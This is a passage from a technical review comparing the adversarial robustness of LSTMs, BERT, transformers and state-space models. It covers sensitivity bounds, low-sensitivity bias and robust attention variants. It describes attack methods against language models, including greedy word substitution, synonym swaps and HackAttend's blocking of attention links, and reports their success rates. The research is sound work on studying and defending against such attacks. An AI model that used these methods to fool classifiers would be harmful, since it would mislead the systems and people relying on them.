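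The printed proof wrongly claims that if you average each coordinate of xᵢ, sign included, the squares of these averages add up to 1. A random direction is as likely to be x as −x, so each average is 0. The bound follows from the average of the squares instead. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. For any fixed vector u, the average of (xᵢ · u)² is therefore ‖u‖²/d, and the average size of xᵢ · u is at most the square root of that, ‖u‖/√d. Here u is QᵀKΔ, whose length is at most Cδ. This correction also gives a tighter limit on the probability of a large change. For d = 768, the probability of a change of 0.1 or more is at most 0.033.

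### What the bound leaves out

Trained models do not scatter their vectors as the theorem requires. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) examined attention sinks, positions that receive a large share of the attention weight despite carrying little meaning. The sink is usually the first token. Its key vector is unusually short, but the query vectors at other positions form small angles with it, so its scores are high throughout the text. When queries share a direction like this, changing one word can shift its score with every other word.

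The bound depends on the assumption about length. BERT normalizes its vectors to a length of about √d before a learned rescaling. For unchanged words of that length, the bound becomes Cδ, which no longer shrinks as d grows. The theorem also averages over random words for a fixed Δ, whereas an attacker tries many replacements and keeps the most damaging one.

Even when the bound holds, it covers only the scores. A change in one score alters the softmax denominator and therefore all the weights in that row. The changed word also has a new value vector, which affects the output at every position that attends to it. Suppose all six scores for "visit" are 0, so that each weight is 1/6, and the score with "enjoyed" rises by 0.0625. Its weight goes from 0.167 to 0.176 and the other five fall to 0.165. If the value vectors have length 1, this shift moves the output by less than 0.02. But if V preserves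 lengths and δ is 0.5, the new value vector alone moves the output by 0.5/6, or about 0.083. The theorem bounds the smaller of these two effects, while the larger depends on how evenly the head spreads its weights, as it did for the mean-pooling models in the 2018 spelling test.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) analyzes the whole layer, including the softmax and the values. It proves that the ratio of the change in output to the change in input has no upper limit. In the proof, one input vector is zero, and the layer's sensitivity grows with the variance of the other vectors, which can be arbitrarily large. If the vectors are limited in size, the ratio has a bound, but that bound grows with the length of the text and the size of the vectors, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). The simple recurrent network has a stronger worst-case guarantee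 because each step multiplies the change by at most ‖B‖, so the ratio has a fixed limit for texts of a given length.

### From one layer to many

Hsieh and colleagues also measured how far the vectors moved when an attack changed one word. After BERT's first layer, the change was large at only a few positions, and it spread to the whole sentence over the later layers. In the LSTM, the change affected more positions from the start. On average, the vectors moved by 0.83 of their original length in the LSTM and by 0.56 in BERT.

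Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, derived a bound on how far a change at one position can move the vector at another after a whole stack of layers. The change can travel along many paths, each taking one step per layer. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each path, adds up the products and multiplies the total by a constant raised to the number of layers. With 32 layers, as in Llama 3.1 8B, and a constant of 2, that last factor exceeds four billion, so the bound shows which weights matter but does not predict how far a vector will move. The calculation holds the attention weights fixed, so it leaves out the effect that Theorem 1 covers, though it includes the value vectors, which Theorem 1 omits.

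Their bound suggests that attention sinks could limit how far a change spreads. The first token has a short value vector, so a head that puts nearly all its weight there adds almost nothing to the other positions and passes on little of any change. In Llama 3.1, 46% of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter model and 78% of those in the 405-billion-parameter model gave the first token an average weight above 0.8. Barbero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, by replacing "greatest" with "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare. The replacement changed the vectors much more when they removed the special token that marks the start of the text. Sinks may therefore make a model more stable, even though they break the theorem's assumption about scattered vectors. But removing the start token can also damage a model in other ways. In a small model trained with this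 token always first, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

Larger changes in a model's vectors do not always produce more errors. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) added typing errors to maths problems and compared the last-layer vectors with those for the clean text. The vectors moved four to five times as far in Llama 3 8B as in Phi-3.5, a smaller transformer from Microsoft, measured by one minus the cosine. But Llama 3 kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers, while Phi-3.5 kept 60% to 72%. For most kinds of noise, the difference grew with depth in Llama 3, while in Phi-3.5 between 34% and 60% of the initial difference had disappeared by the last layer.

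Labiosa and colleagues then replaced the vectors of one layer at a time with those from the clean text. This tended to repair more answers in layers where the vectors had moved less, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88 in the two models. Neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each correlation is based on the equivalent of three to five independent observations. Still, the LSTM's 0.83 against BERT's 0.56 is weak evidence about robustness unless attacks on the answers rank the two models the same way.

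### Single-word attacks on LSTMs and transformers

Hsieh and colleagues attacked a bidirectional LSTM, BERT, and a three-layer BERT without pretraining. The LSTM had an attention layer on top, so the comparison is between recurrence with attention and attention alone. For each task they drew 100 texts that all the models had classified correctly, and each attack changed one word.

The synonym attack tries listed synonyms for each word in turn. The attention attacks try random words in place of the word with the highest or lowest attention weight until the answer changes. The greedy attack picks the most important word much as TextFooler does, then tries replacements from the whole vocabulary. A constrained version chooses the replacement that changes the sentence's vector least.

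| Attack success rate (%) | LSTM, Yelp | BERT, Yelp | BERT without pretraining, Yelp | LSTM, MultiNLI | BERT, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word and replacement | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 17.8 | 9.2 |
| Listed synonyms | 27 | 6 | 15 | 63 | 56 |
| Least-attended word | 16 | 11 | 32 | 57 | 53 |
| Most-attended word | 62 | 17 | 35 | 78 | 54 |
| Greedy | 79 | 52 | 53 | 95 | 75 |
| Greedy, constrained | 78 | 50 | 53 | 95 | 75 |

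The three-layer model is the best evidence that design affects robustness. It had no pretraining, and its accuracy on Yelp before the attack was 87.3%, below the LSTM's 90.7% and BERT's 93.7%. Yet the greedy attack changed only 53% of its answers, compared with 79% of the LSTM's. The full BERT, with pretraining and more layers, did no better against this attack, though it resisted synonyms better. The three-layer model was too inaccurate on MultiNLI to include, so the results on that task can't separate the effect of design from that of pretraining. BERT was also more accurate than the LSTM on MultiNLI before the attack, at 83.5% against 76%.

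In Hsieh and colleagues' table, replacing the least-attended word changed 32% of the unpretrained transformer's answers and 16% of the LSTM's. This is an exception to their description of both transformers as consistently more robust than the LSTM. With 100 texts, the difference is nearly three times its standard error. Synonyms changed 15% of the unpretrained transformer's answers and 27% of the LSTM's, but that difference is only about twice its standard error, so the exception is at least as well supported as the transformer's advantage on synonyms.

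The most-attended word is a better target in the LSTM than in BERT. The LSTM's single attention layer directly helps form the sentence vector, so a high weight marks a word that matters to the answer. For BERT, the attackers averaged attention over the 12 heads of the first layer, which is much further from the answer. The gap between 62% and 17% may therefore partly reflect how useful the attention weights were to the attackers.

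One pair of examples shows that a model's answer can change even when its attention weights barely do. In "I truly enjoyed my visit here", the LSTM gave "enjoyed" a weight of 0.528. When the attack replaced "my" with "cello", that weight fell to 0.309 and the LSTM's answer changed from favourable to unfavourable. In BERT, replacing "enjoyed" with "jammed" changed no weight by more than about 0.01, but the answer still changed. The new word presumably affected the answer through its value vector.

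Neither of these edits is a fair rewording, and the human check suggests that many others were not either. When people judged the texts from the constrained greedy attack, 52.1% of their judgements matched the original label for texts that fooled the LSTM and 68.8% for texts that fooled BERT. Guessing would give about 50%. Multiplying each attack success rate by the share of matching judgements gives 41% for the LSTM and 34% for BERT, a gap of six or seven points instead of 28. This correction is rough because it treats a share of judgements as a share of texts, but most of the original gap may come from edits that changed or obscured the meaning.

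The LSTM's disadvantage also narrows when an attack is allowed to change more words. In Jin and colleagues' test on MR, TextFooler flipped 96% of their LSTM's correct answers and 87% of BERT's.

Hsieh and colleagues tested English-to-German translation by changing up to three words in a sentence to make a chosen word appear in the output. This worked on 27.5% of 200 sentences for an LSTM and 10.5% for a six-layer transformer. For example, changing "in this vein" to "as this vein" led the transformer to use the German word "Art". They also replaced one word per sentence with a common misspelling. BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation, fell from 25.10 to 13.44 for the LSTM and from 34.90 to 26.02 for the transformer, losses of 46% and 25%. Differences in training may explain part of both results, because the transformer was a ready-made public model, while Hsieh and colleagues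 trained the LSTM themselves on 453,000 sentence pairs.

### Changing the attention weights directly

Hsieh and colleagues reason that a changed word has little effect because it changes only a few attention scores by much. In *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether disturbing a few scores is enough to change an answer. Their method, HackAttend, leaves the text unchanged and blocks selected links between tokens inside BERT, so that one position can no longer use information from another in a given attention head.

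HackAttend blocks all the heads in each layer in turn and ranks the layers by how much the model's confidence falls. It then ranks the heads within each layer the same way. Within a head, it uses gradients to find the links whose removal should increase the error most, blocks the top 1% and checks whether the model's answer changes. If it doesn't, HackAttend moves on to the next head.

This changed 98.9% of BERT's correct answers on DREAM (questions about dialogues), 99.9% on HellaSwag and 100% on ReClor (logical reasoning), but only 27.4% on the sentiment task SST-2. Liong and colleagues suggest that a few keywords often determine a sentence's sentiment, so the model depends less on links between words. If so, the large differences on Yelp may be weak evidence about tasks where those links matter more.

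The near-total success on the other three tasks also reflects how easily the answers changed. Blocking links at random changed 62% of the answers on DREAM, 88% on HellaSwag and 78% on ReClor, but 0.6% on SST-2. BERT's clean accuracy on HellaSwag was 39.6%, about 15 points above chance. Liong and colleagues may also have blocked more than the stated 1% of links. With texts of at most 128 tokens, 1% of the links in a head is at most 164, but they report an average of 2,151 blocked links per altered head on ReClor.

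The experiment shows that a sparse disturbance can still do harm, which weakens the argument from Theorem 1 to robustness. Liong and colleagues tested no recurrent model, so the experiment does not show that attention is worse than recurrence. An attacker who can only submit text could not block links in this way, and an ordinary word change may never have the same effect.

Liong and colleagues also tried blocking random links during training. This raised accuracy from 0.8% to 51.4% on ReClor texts altered by TextFooler, and from 51.8% to 52.8% on clean text. These scores appear to come from a fixed set of texts, and a targeted attack might lower them. HackAttend still succeeded on 100% of the ReClor answers after this training.

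### Later comparisons

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, made nearly the same comparison without pretraining and found the opposite. On SST-2, their LSTM and three-layer transformer had almost the same clean accuracy, 81.7% and 82.1%. A genetic attack that swaps in listed synonyms succeeded against 60% of the LSTM's answers and 73% of the transformer's. BAE, an attack that uses BERT to propose replacements, succeeded against 68.3% and 74.3%. Pretrained BERT was again the most robust, with the two attacks succeeding against 41% and 61.5% of its answers, but it was also far more accurate before the attacks, at 92.7%.

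Several differences could explain the reversal. Zhang and colleagues gave the LSTM pretrained word vectors but describe none for the transformer, whose layers were only 64 units wide. Their texts were single sentences instead of whole reviews, and their attacks could change several words. The genetic attack ran on only 100 texts, so its 13-point gap is about twice the standard error, but BAE ran on 872 texts and produced a gap in the same direction. Because the two studies conflict, the lower attack success rate that Hsieh and colleagues found for their unpretrained transformer is not good evidence that attention has a general advantage.

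Results from translation are mixed too. In *Seq2Sick* (2018), an attack that forces one chosen word into the output had a 17% lower success rate against a transformer that reads word pieces. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) found transformers less robust than LSTMs when the attack replaced words with close neighbours in embedding space. The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that, on a scale from 0 to 100, these replacements damaged the LSTM's translations from Czech, German and French into English by 15.0 to 15.6 points, and the transformer's by 18.6 to 20.7 points. Swapping characters did more damage to the LSTM's translations. The result for close neighbours is hard to reconcile with Hsieh and colleagues' explanation, because Theorem 1 describes small changes in embedding space.

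Other comparisons cannot separate the effect of attention from that of pretraining. In *Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020), changing one word in Amazon reviews lowered the accuracy of an LSTM by three points and that of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, by one point. The paper attributes the difference to attention, but DistilBERT was also pretrained.

In a more demanding test, Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between designs. They changed a word or two in each test sentence to produce similar, natural sentences, which could differ in meaning from the original. Then they checked whether swapping a single synonym, such as "movie" for "film", changed the model's answer on any of the new sentences. They found such a sentence for 95.8% of the test examples with the LSTM, 95.4% with the three-layer transformer and 94.3% with BERT. Some of these swaps were not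 fair tests because they changed the sentiment. In a sample from a wider version of the search, people judged that the sentiment stayed the same in 71% of cases.

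## Why transformers tend to learn functions that change little

Attacks show how a trained model behaves, but not why training produced that model instead of another that fits the same data. One proposed explanation for transformers is that training favours functions whose output rarely changes when one part of the input does, a tendency called low-sensitivity bias. The evidence for this bias is strong for strings of zeros and ones and mixed for text. Even where the bias exists, it protects more against random changes than against changes an attacker has chosen.

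### Three small functions

For a function f that maps a string of n bits to one of two answers, the sensitivity at an input x, written s(f, x), is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the answer. The average sensitivity of f is the mean of s(f, x) over all 2ⁿ inputs.

Three bits give eight possible inputs. A function that copies the first bit has a sensitivity of 1 at every input, so its average is 1. Majority returns whichever value occurs at least twice. No single flip changes its answer at 000 or 111, but at each of the other six inputs, two of the three possible flips do. At 110, for example, flipping either of the ones changes the majority. The average is (2 × 0 + 6 × 2)/8 = 1.5. Parity indicates whether the number of ones is even or odd, so every flip changes the answer and the average is 3.

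The differences in average sensitivity between the three functions grow with input length. For 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 1 for copying, about 8 for majority and 101 for parity. Majority has a sensitivity of 51 on the about 16% of inputs with 50 or 51 ones, and 0 on all the others.

Dividing the average by n gives the probability that flipping one random bit of a random input changes the answer. For a function picked at random from all possible ones, this probability is about one half.

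### Transformers and LSTMs on strings of bits

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared untrained transformers and LSTMs. When they drew the weights uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers had a sensitivity near zero, and the LSTMs had much higher values. With the usual starting weights, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower. They also checked how often random networks computed parity on five-bit strings, which is only one of 4.3 billion possible functions. About one in 30,000 LSTMs computed it, but none of 10 million transformers did.

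In the main test, transformers and LSTMs trained on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until they reproduced every label. The training data did not determine the answers for the other trillion or so strings, so a network's sensitivity on those strings reflects its inductive bias. Across 15 such datasets, with 100 trained models for each, the transformers consistently had lower sensitivity than the LSTMs.

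Transformers and LSTMs also differed in what they could learn. When the label was the parity of four particular bits in a 40-bit string, transformers trained on 30,000 examples generalized well. LSTMs got every training example right but did little better than guessing on new strings. On the parity of all 40 bits, the LSTMs generalized easily and the transformers failed. On the four-bit task, the transformers still generalized perfectly when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. This is robustness to errors in training data rather than to perturbations of a test input, and Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that the low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain it.

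They found that transformers trained on film reviews (SST and IMDB) did not end with lower sensitivity than LSTMs trained on the same data. To measure sensitivity, they replaced each word in turn with random words and recorded how much the predictions changed. In another version, they added random noise to each word's embedding.

### Noise in word vectors

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, found that a transformer was less sensitive than an LSTM on text. They trained a RoBERTa transformer and an LSTM with the same number of layers from scratch on two tasks, both of which involve judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Then they added noise to one token's embedding at a time and counted how often the answer changed. On MRPC, which uses news sentences, the rate was 0.15 for the LSTM and 0.002 for the transformer. On QQP, which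 uses questions, it was 0.09 for the LSTM and 0.03 for the transformer. The LSTM was more sensitive to later tokens than to earlier ones, while the transformer's sensitivity was more even across positions.

Both teams used noise with a variance of 15, so the different tasks may explain why they disagree. They may also disagree because Vasudeva and colleagues normalized the embeddings first, and Bhattamishra and colleagues do not describe doing so. Without normalization, the same noise can be large relative to one model's embeddings and small relative to another's. Even with normalization, the noise in each coordinate is typically almost four times as large as the coordinate itself, which is closer to overwriting a word than to replacing it with a synonym.

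Vasudeva and colleagues also built artificial data in which two rules predicted the label equally well, one based on a rare marker token and the other on the balance among many common tokens. When each input contained three copies of the marker, replacing any single token could not remove the signal, and a one-layer attention model learned the marker rule. When there was one copy and a clearer balance, it learned the balance rule. In both cases it learned the rule with lower sensitivity, which had more redundant evidence.

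Vasudeva and colleagues tested robustness directly only on images, and ran no comparable test with typos, synonyms or attacks on text. They trained transformers and convolutional networks to similar training accuracy on small photographs, then tested them on copies with 14 kinds of blur, noise, weather and digital damage. The two transformers had sensitivities of 0.005 and 0.001, compared with 0.08 and 0.37 for the two convolutional networks, and were more accurate on almost all the corruptions. Penalizing sensitivity during training made a transformer even more robust, mainly to noise and blur. This is better evidence that low sensitivity improves robustness than the comparison between designs, because the architecture stayed the same. But the penalty relied on noisy images, so the model had trained on something close to the test.

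### Why sensitive solutions are fragile

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains the bias through the weights that a sensitive function requires. Attention averages over tokens, and in a text of n tokens the average weight is 1/n, so changing one token usually moves the output only a little. To compute parity, a network must amplify each of these small differences until it reverses the answer. The score-change bound also limits the effect of a single word, but it applies to one attention layer, while Hahn and Rofin analyse the whole network.

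Large weights can supply some of the amplification. Layer normalization can supply the rest. This step subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides the result by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is the variance of the coordinates and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the coordinates are nearly equal, the divisor is tiny. With ε = 0 and σ = 0.01, the step magnifies differences a hundredfold. Hahn and Rofin combine the largest such factors from all the layers into a quantity they call the blowup, and prove that

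C × average of blowup² ≥ as(f)/√(n log n) − H/n.

Here as(f) is the average sensitivity, H is the number of attention heads, and C grows with the size of the weights. For parity, the first term on the right is about 4.7 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000 bits (using natural logarithms). For majority, it is below 0.4 at 100 bits and keeps falling. Unlike majority, parity therefore needs ever larger weights or an ever larger blowup as inputs lengthen.

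A large blowup is fragile because the coordinates must almost cancel on very many inputs. A slight random change to the weights disrupts this cancellation, which reduces the amplification and makes the network's function much less sensitive. Hahn and Rofin's main theorem covers networks that are wide relative to their depth and have outputs of −1 or 1. For very long inputs, even a tiny random change to the weights alters the output by a mean squared amount of at least about as(f)/n. This lower bound is 1 for parity, which equals the error of a model that always outputs 0. For majority and copying, the bound approaches 0, so the theorem doesn't rule out a robust solution.

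A network that computes parity is thus at a sharp minimum, a point where the training error is low but rises steeply in most directions. Random starting weights are unlikely to be near such a point. According to other research, training also tends to settle in flatter regions. The proof does not show this, because it describes the shape of the error surface, not the path training takes across it.

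Hahn and Rofin's experiments fit the theory at short lengths. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. The minima for parity became steadily sharper as the strings got longer, while those for majority and copying stayed orders of magnitude flatter. The difficulty applies to answers computed in a single pass, because parity became easy when the network wrote out the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous answer and one new bit, so its sensitivity is low, and the minima stayed flat even at about 300 bits.

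In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows little faster than √n, so it cannot compute parity. They also construct a four-layer transformer that computes parity without layer normalization. This is consistent with Hahn and Rofin because the construction's position vectors grow with input length, which increases C. The construction does not show that training would find such weights.

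Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, argue that average sensitivity is the wrong quantity to track. They prove that, on long enough inputs, a randomly initialized transformer almost surely has many inputs where flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Neither parity nor copying one bit has such inputs, so they conclude that transformers cannot learn either function for all lengths. They also show that if ε is above zero, as it is in ordinary software, no transformer can recognize any non-constant function at every length with a fixed margin of confidence. Yet transformers easily learn to copy a bit at the lengths people have tested, so results about unlimited length are a weak guide to how they handle short texts such as a 200-word film review.

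### How much sensitivity language tasks need

Real tasks are much less sensitive than parity, but their sensitivity varies widely. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, estimated how many separate parts of a text can change the answer on their own. They divided a text into non-overlapping groups of words, had a language model propose plausible replacements for each group, and labelled the results with RoBERTa on a scale from −1 to 1. For each group, the variance of these labels is 0 if the replacements never matter and 1 if they reverse the answer half the time. The block sensitivity is the sum of these variances for the division that gives the largest total.

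"A gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scored 0.93, because changing a single adjective rarely makes the review unfavourable. "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" scored 1.88. Three separate edits reversed its label, including one that produced "Not a funny story, just bad behavior". Of the 15 tasks, RTE, MRPC and a pronoun-resolution task had the highest average scores, while sentiment and other simple classification tasks had low ones. In one RTE pair, changing any of five separate parts could remove the entailment, for instance changing "Steve Jobs worked for Apple" to "Steve Jobs worked for Google". The large gap between RTE and sentiment remained when people, rather than RoBERTa, labelled the altered texts.

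LSTMs without pretraining improved less over always guessing the most common label on tasks with higher block sensitivity (correlation −0.82). For pretrained RoBERTa, the correlation was only −0.05. Hahn and colleagues suggest that pretraining supplies vectors from which even a low-sensitivity function can compute the answer. If so, an architecture's bias on raw bits is a poor guide to how a pretrained model will perform on a high-sensitivity task.

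### Random changes and chosen changes

An attack succeeds if any one change to the input alters the output, while average sensitivity measures how many of the possible changes do. A function can therefore have lower average sensitivity than another and still be easier to attack, as a calculation for 101 bits shows.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Answers changed by one random flip | By the best single flip | By the best five flips or fewer |
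|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one bit | 1 | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority | 8.0 | 8% | 16% | 68% |
| Parity | 101 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Copying one input bit has the lowest average sensitivity, but an attacker who knows which bit matters can always change the output. Hsieh and colleagues found a similar gap in their attacks on Yelp reviews, where random replacements almost never changed an answer but the greedy attack changed more than half.

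Vasudeva and colleagues prove a link between sensitivity and robustness, but it depends on the maximum sensitivity m, not the average. If each bit keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise takes a random one, the answer changes with probability at most

½ × (1 − ρ^(m²)).

With ρ = 0.9, the limit for copying is 5%. For majority on 101 bits, m is 51 and the limit is 50%, which is no better than guessing. The result also applies only to random noise.

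A model can have low average sensitivity and still interpret "not" correctly. If one word in a 20-word review decides the verdict, replacing a random word changes the verdict at most 5% of the time. But a model may learn to ignore decisive negations if they are rare in the training data, because a function that ignores them fits almost as well and is less sensitive. Other tasks depend on a single token in every example. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes a path-finding task in which changing the one token that names the target changes the entire correct output.

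A preference for simple functions can be a handicap. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) argues, from experiments on small feedforward networks, that this preference works well on average but depends on design details such as the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that LSTMs generally failed to learn Boolean functions from inputs with noisy bits, while transformers learned only some, and it attributes the transformers' failures to their bias toward low-sensitivity functions.

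The same doubt applies to the transformer that changed its answer for only one in 500 noisy tokens on MRPC. Hahn and colleagues estimate that MRPC is among the most sensitive of the 15 tasks, which means that many plausible edits to its sentences should change the correct answer. The model may have been robust to noise, or it may have relied so little on individual words that it would also miss edits that change the meaning. Adding noise to embeddings cannot distinguish these explanations, because a randomly altered vector has no correct label.

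## Changed attention and state-space models

Some newer designs replace the softmax weights of standard attention with weights calculated another way. Others drop the comparisons between positions and carry information forward in a memory of fixed size, mainly to reduce the computation needed for long texts. Several of these changes could plausibly also make a model more robust, but there are few tests of them on altered text.

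### Random attention weights

In softmax attention, the same text always produces the same weights. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Attention Belief Networks*, made the weights random. Where softmax computes exp(s) from a score s, their network draws a positive number

r = λ × (−log(1 − ε))^(1/k),

with ε picked at random between 0 and 1, and then divides by the total for the row as usual. The network computes both λ, which sets the typical size of the draw, and k, which controls its spread. In the simplest version, λ keeps the average draw equal to exp(s). If that average is 1 and k is 1, then ε = 0.1 gives a draw of 0.11 and ε = 0.9 gives 2.30. A larger k brings the draws closer together, and k rises with the score, so high-scoring links tend to vary less in proportion to their size.

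Random connections were meant to make it harder for an attacker to build a perturbation that fools the network. To test this, Zhang, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, with ordinary and with random attention, and ran 1,000 attacks on each model. Averaged over five tasks, the share of failed attacks rose from 23.5% to 28.0% for TextBugger, which misspells words as well as replacing them, and from 29.6% to 32.4% for BAE. Most of the gain came from the sentiment task SST-2, where the share rose from 40.1% to 55.5% for TextBugger and from 13.9% to 25.7% for BAE. On the other four tasks, the average gain was less than two percentage points for TextBugger and about half a point for BAE. On the duplicate-question task QQP, random attention made BAE more successful.

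It is also unclear whether randomness at test time caused the gain. Zhang, Fan and colleagues replaced the random weights with their averages when they tested accuracy. If they also did this in the attack tests, the attacked model was not random, and any benefit came from training with noise. If the weights did vary, each query returned a slightly different confidence score, which can mislead a search like TextFooler's without improving the model's answers. An attacker could then remove the noise by averaging the scores from several queries.

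### Subtracting one attention map from another

Differential attention computes two sets of attention weights, A₁ and A₂, from separate queries and keys, and outputs

(A₁ − λA₂)V,

where V holds the value vectors and λ is a learned number that usually starts at 0.8. The subtraction should cancel the weight that both maps give to irrelevant words. In "I truly enjoyed my visit here", suppose the first map gives "enjoyed" a weight of 0.5 and the other five words 0.1 each, while the second gives them 0.375 and 0.125. With λ = 0.8, the difference is 0.2 for "enjoyed" and 0 for every other word. A normalization step then rescales the output.

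The same subtraction can magnify a perturbation. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, show that the sensitivity of the combined map equals that of A₁ multiplied by

√(1 + λ²ρ² − 2λρ cos θ).

Here ρ is the sensitivity of A₂ divided by that of A₁, and θ is the angle between their gradients, which describe how each map responds to small changes in the input. If the maps are equally sensitive and λ is 0.8, the factor is 0.2 when they respond in the same direction and 1.8 when they respond in opposite directions. It exceeds 1 whenever cos θ is below 0.4, which includes cases where the two responses partly agree. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training pushes the gradients apart, because the subtraction sharpens the focus only if the maps weight the same words differently.

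In their experiments on images, small classifiers with a single layer of differential attention were easier to fool than standard ones. On a set of small photographs, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range fooled the differential model 85% of the time when λ started at 0.8, but 41% when it started at 0.5 and 42% at 0.95. With more layers, the differential models became harder to fool than standard ones with such small changes, apparently because each layer cancelled some of the disturbance. Changes four times as large fooled both designs at high rates. Replacing a word moves its embedding in one large step, so these results are weak evidence about typos or synonyms.

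### Treating odd words as outliers

Statisticians have long known how to keep a few bad measurements from ruining an average, and Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, applied their methods to attention. They start from the formula

z = Σⱼ vⱼ K(q − kⱼ) / Σⱼ K(q − kⱼ),

where K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when the key equals the query. This is an average of the values whose keys lie near the query. If all the keys have the same length, it is exactly softmax attention, because ‖q − kⱼ‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖kⱼ‖² − 2q · kⱼ and only the last term differs between keys.

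One remedy multiplies each K by an extra weight that is small for keys far from the bulk of the others. Another uses the median of means. For example, the average of 1, 2, 3, 2, 2 and 50 is 10, but splitting the numbers into the pairs (1, 2), (3, 2) and (2, 50) gives averages of 1.5, 2.5 and 26, whose median is 2.5. In attention, the model samples several subsets of the words, computes the average K in each, and attends only to the subset with the median value. But each subset in Han and colleagues' language experiments was 80% as long as the text, so any given word, including an outlier, would probably appear in most subsets. The usual guarantee for the median of means therefore does not apply, because it requires most groups to be free of outliers.

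Han and colleagues trained small language models on clean Wikipedia text and replaced some words in the test text with the meaningless token "AAA". *Elliptical Attention* (2024) repeated the test with a design that stretches the neighbourhood around each query in some directions, replacing 2.5% of the words. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Attention | Perplexity, clean text | Perplexity, words replaced |
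|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 34.29 | 74.56 |
| Extra weights against outliers | 32.18 | 54.97 |
| Median of means | 34.68 | 52.14 |
| Elliptical | 32.00 | 52.59 |

The improvement is large, and only the median method does worse on clean text. But "AAA" is close to an ideal outlier, since it resembles no real word in the passage. These methods are unlikely to discount a well-chosen synonym, because it is not an outlier. They may instead discount an unusual word that decides the meaning. The test would not detect that error, because it measures perplexity and has no meaning-changing edits or correct labels.

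### A memory of fixed size

Softmax attention takes about n² comparisons for a text of n tokens. Linear attention avoids this by replacing exp(q · k) with φ(q) · φ(k), where φ transforms each vector separately. Leaving out the division by the total weight, the output at position t becomes

zₜ = Sₜφ(qₜ), with Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜφ(kₜ)ᵀ.

The matrix S is a running summary of the text. It has the same size after ten tokens as after ten thousand, so the computation grows only in proportion to n. But the plain version never removes anything from S. Gated linear attention multiplies each entry of the old summary by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token:

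Sₜ = Gₜ ⊙ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The model can therefore learn to let irrelevant material fade, which might help against added noise.

State-space models reach a similar rule from control theory. Mamba, the best known of them, updates a hidden state h and reads its output y from it:

hₜ = Āₜhₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜxₜ, yₜ = Cₜhₜ, with Āₜ = exp(ΔₜA).

The entries of A are negative, and the model computes a positive number Δₜ from the current token. If A is −1, the model keeps 90% of the old state at a token with Δ = 0.1 and 5% at a token with Δ = 3, so Δ works much like an LSTM's forget gate.

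Unrolling these equations gives a kind of attention weight. As Schneider, Zimerman and Nachmani (2025), in *Differential Mamba*, explain, the influence of token j on a later position t is

Cₜ × Āₜ × Āₜ₋₁ × … × Āⱼ₊₁ × B̄ⱼ.

Every token between the two can shrink this product. In softmax attention, an added word can take weight from an earlier one, but the earlier word's key and value stay available to every later position. A perturbation that makes Mamba discard earlier information may therefore do lasting damage. Later text also tends to have more influence. In *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025), the average influence score in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba was 282 when the critical part of the prompt came at the end and 254 when it came at the front.

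Schneider and colleagues suspected that Mamba gives irrelevant text even more weight than a transformer does, and applied the differential idea by subtracting the output of one Mamba block from that of another. They tested models with 370 million parameters on questions whose answers depend on a few facts buried in long, irrelevant prose. After both models had trained on these tasks, the differential version scored up to 2.11 times as high as the original, with the largest gains on long texts. This supports the idea that subtraction helps a model ignore added text, but the experiment did not test typos, synonyms or attacks.

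### Three language models on AdvGLUE

*Towards Resilient and Efficient LLMs* (Fan and Tao, 2024) compares Transformer++, which uses softmax attention, with a gated linear attention model and MatMul-free LM. MatMul-free LM restricts most weights to −1, 0 or 1, so that additions can replace multiplications, and uses a recurrent unit instead of attention. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens from the same text collection. Fan and Tao fine-tuned the models on sentiment, duplicate questions and two inference tasks, for up to one pass through the training data, and tested them on GLUE and AdvGLUE.

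| Measure (%) | Transformer++ | Gated linear attention | MatMul-free |
|---|---|---|---|
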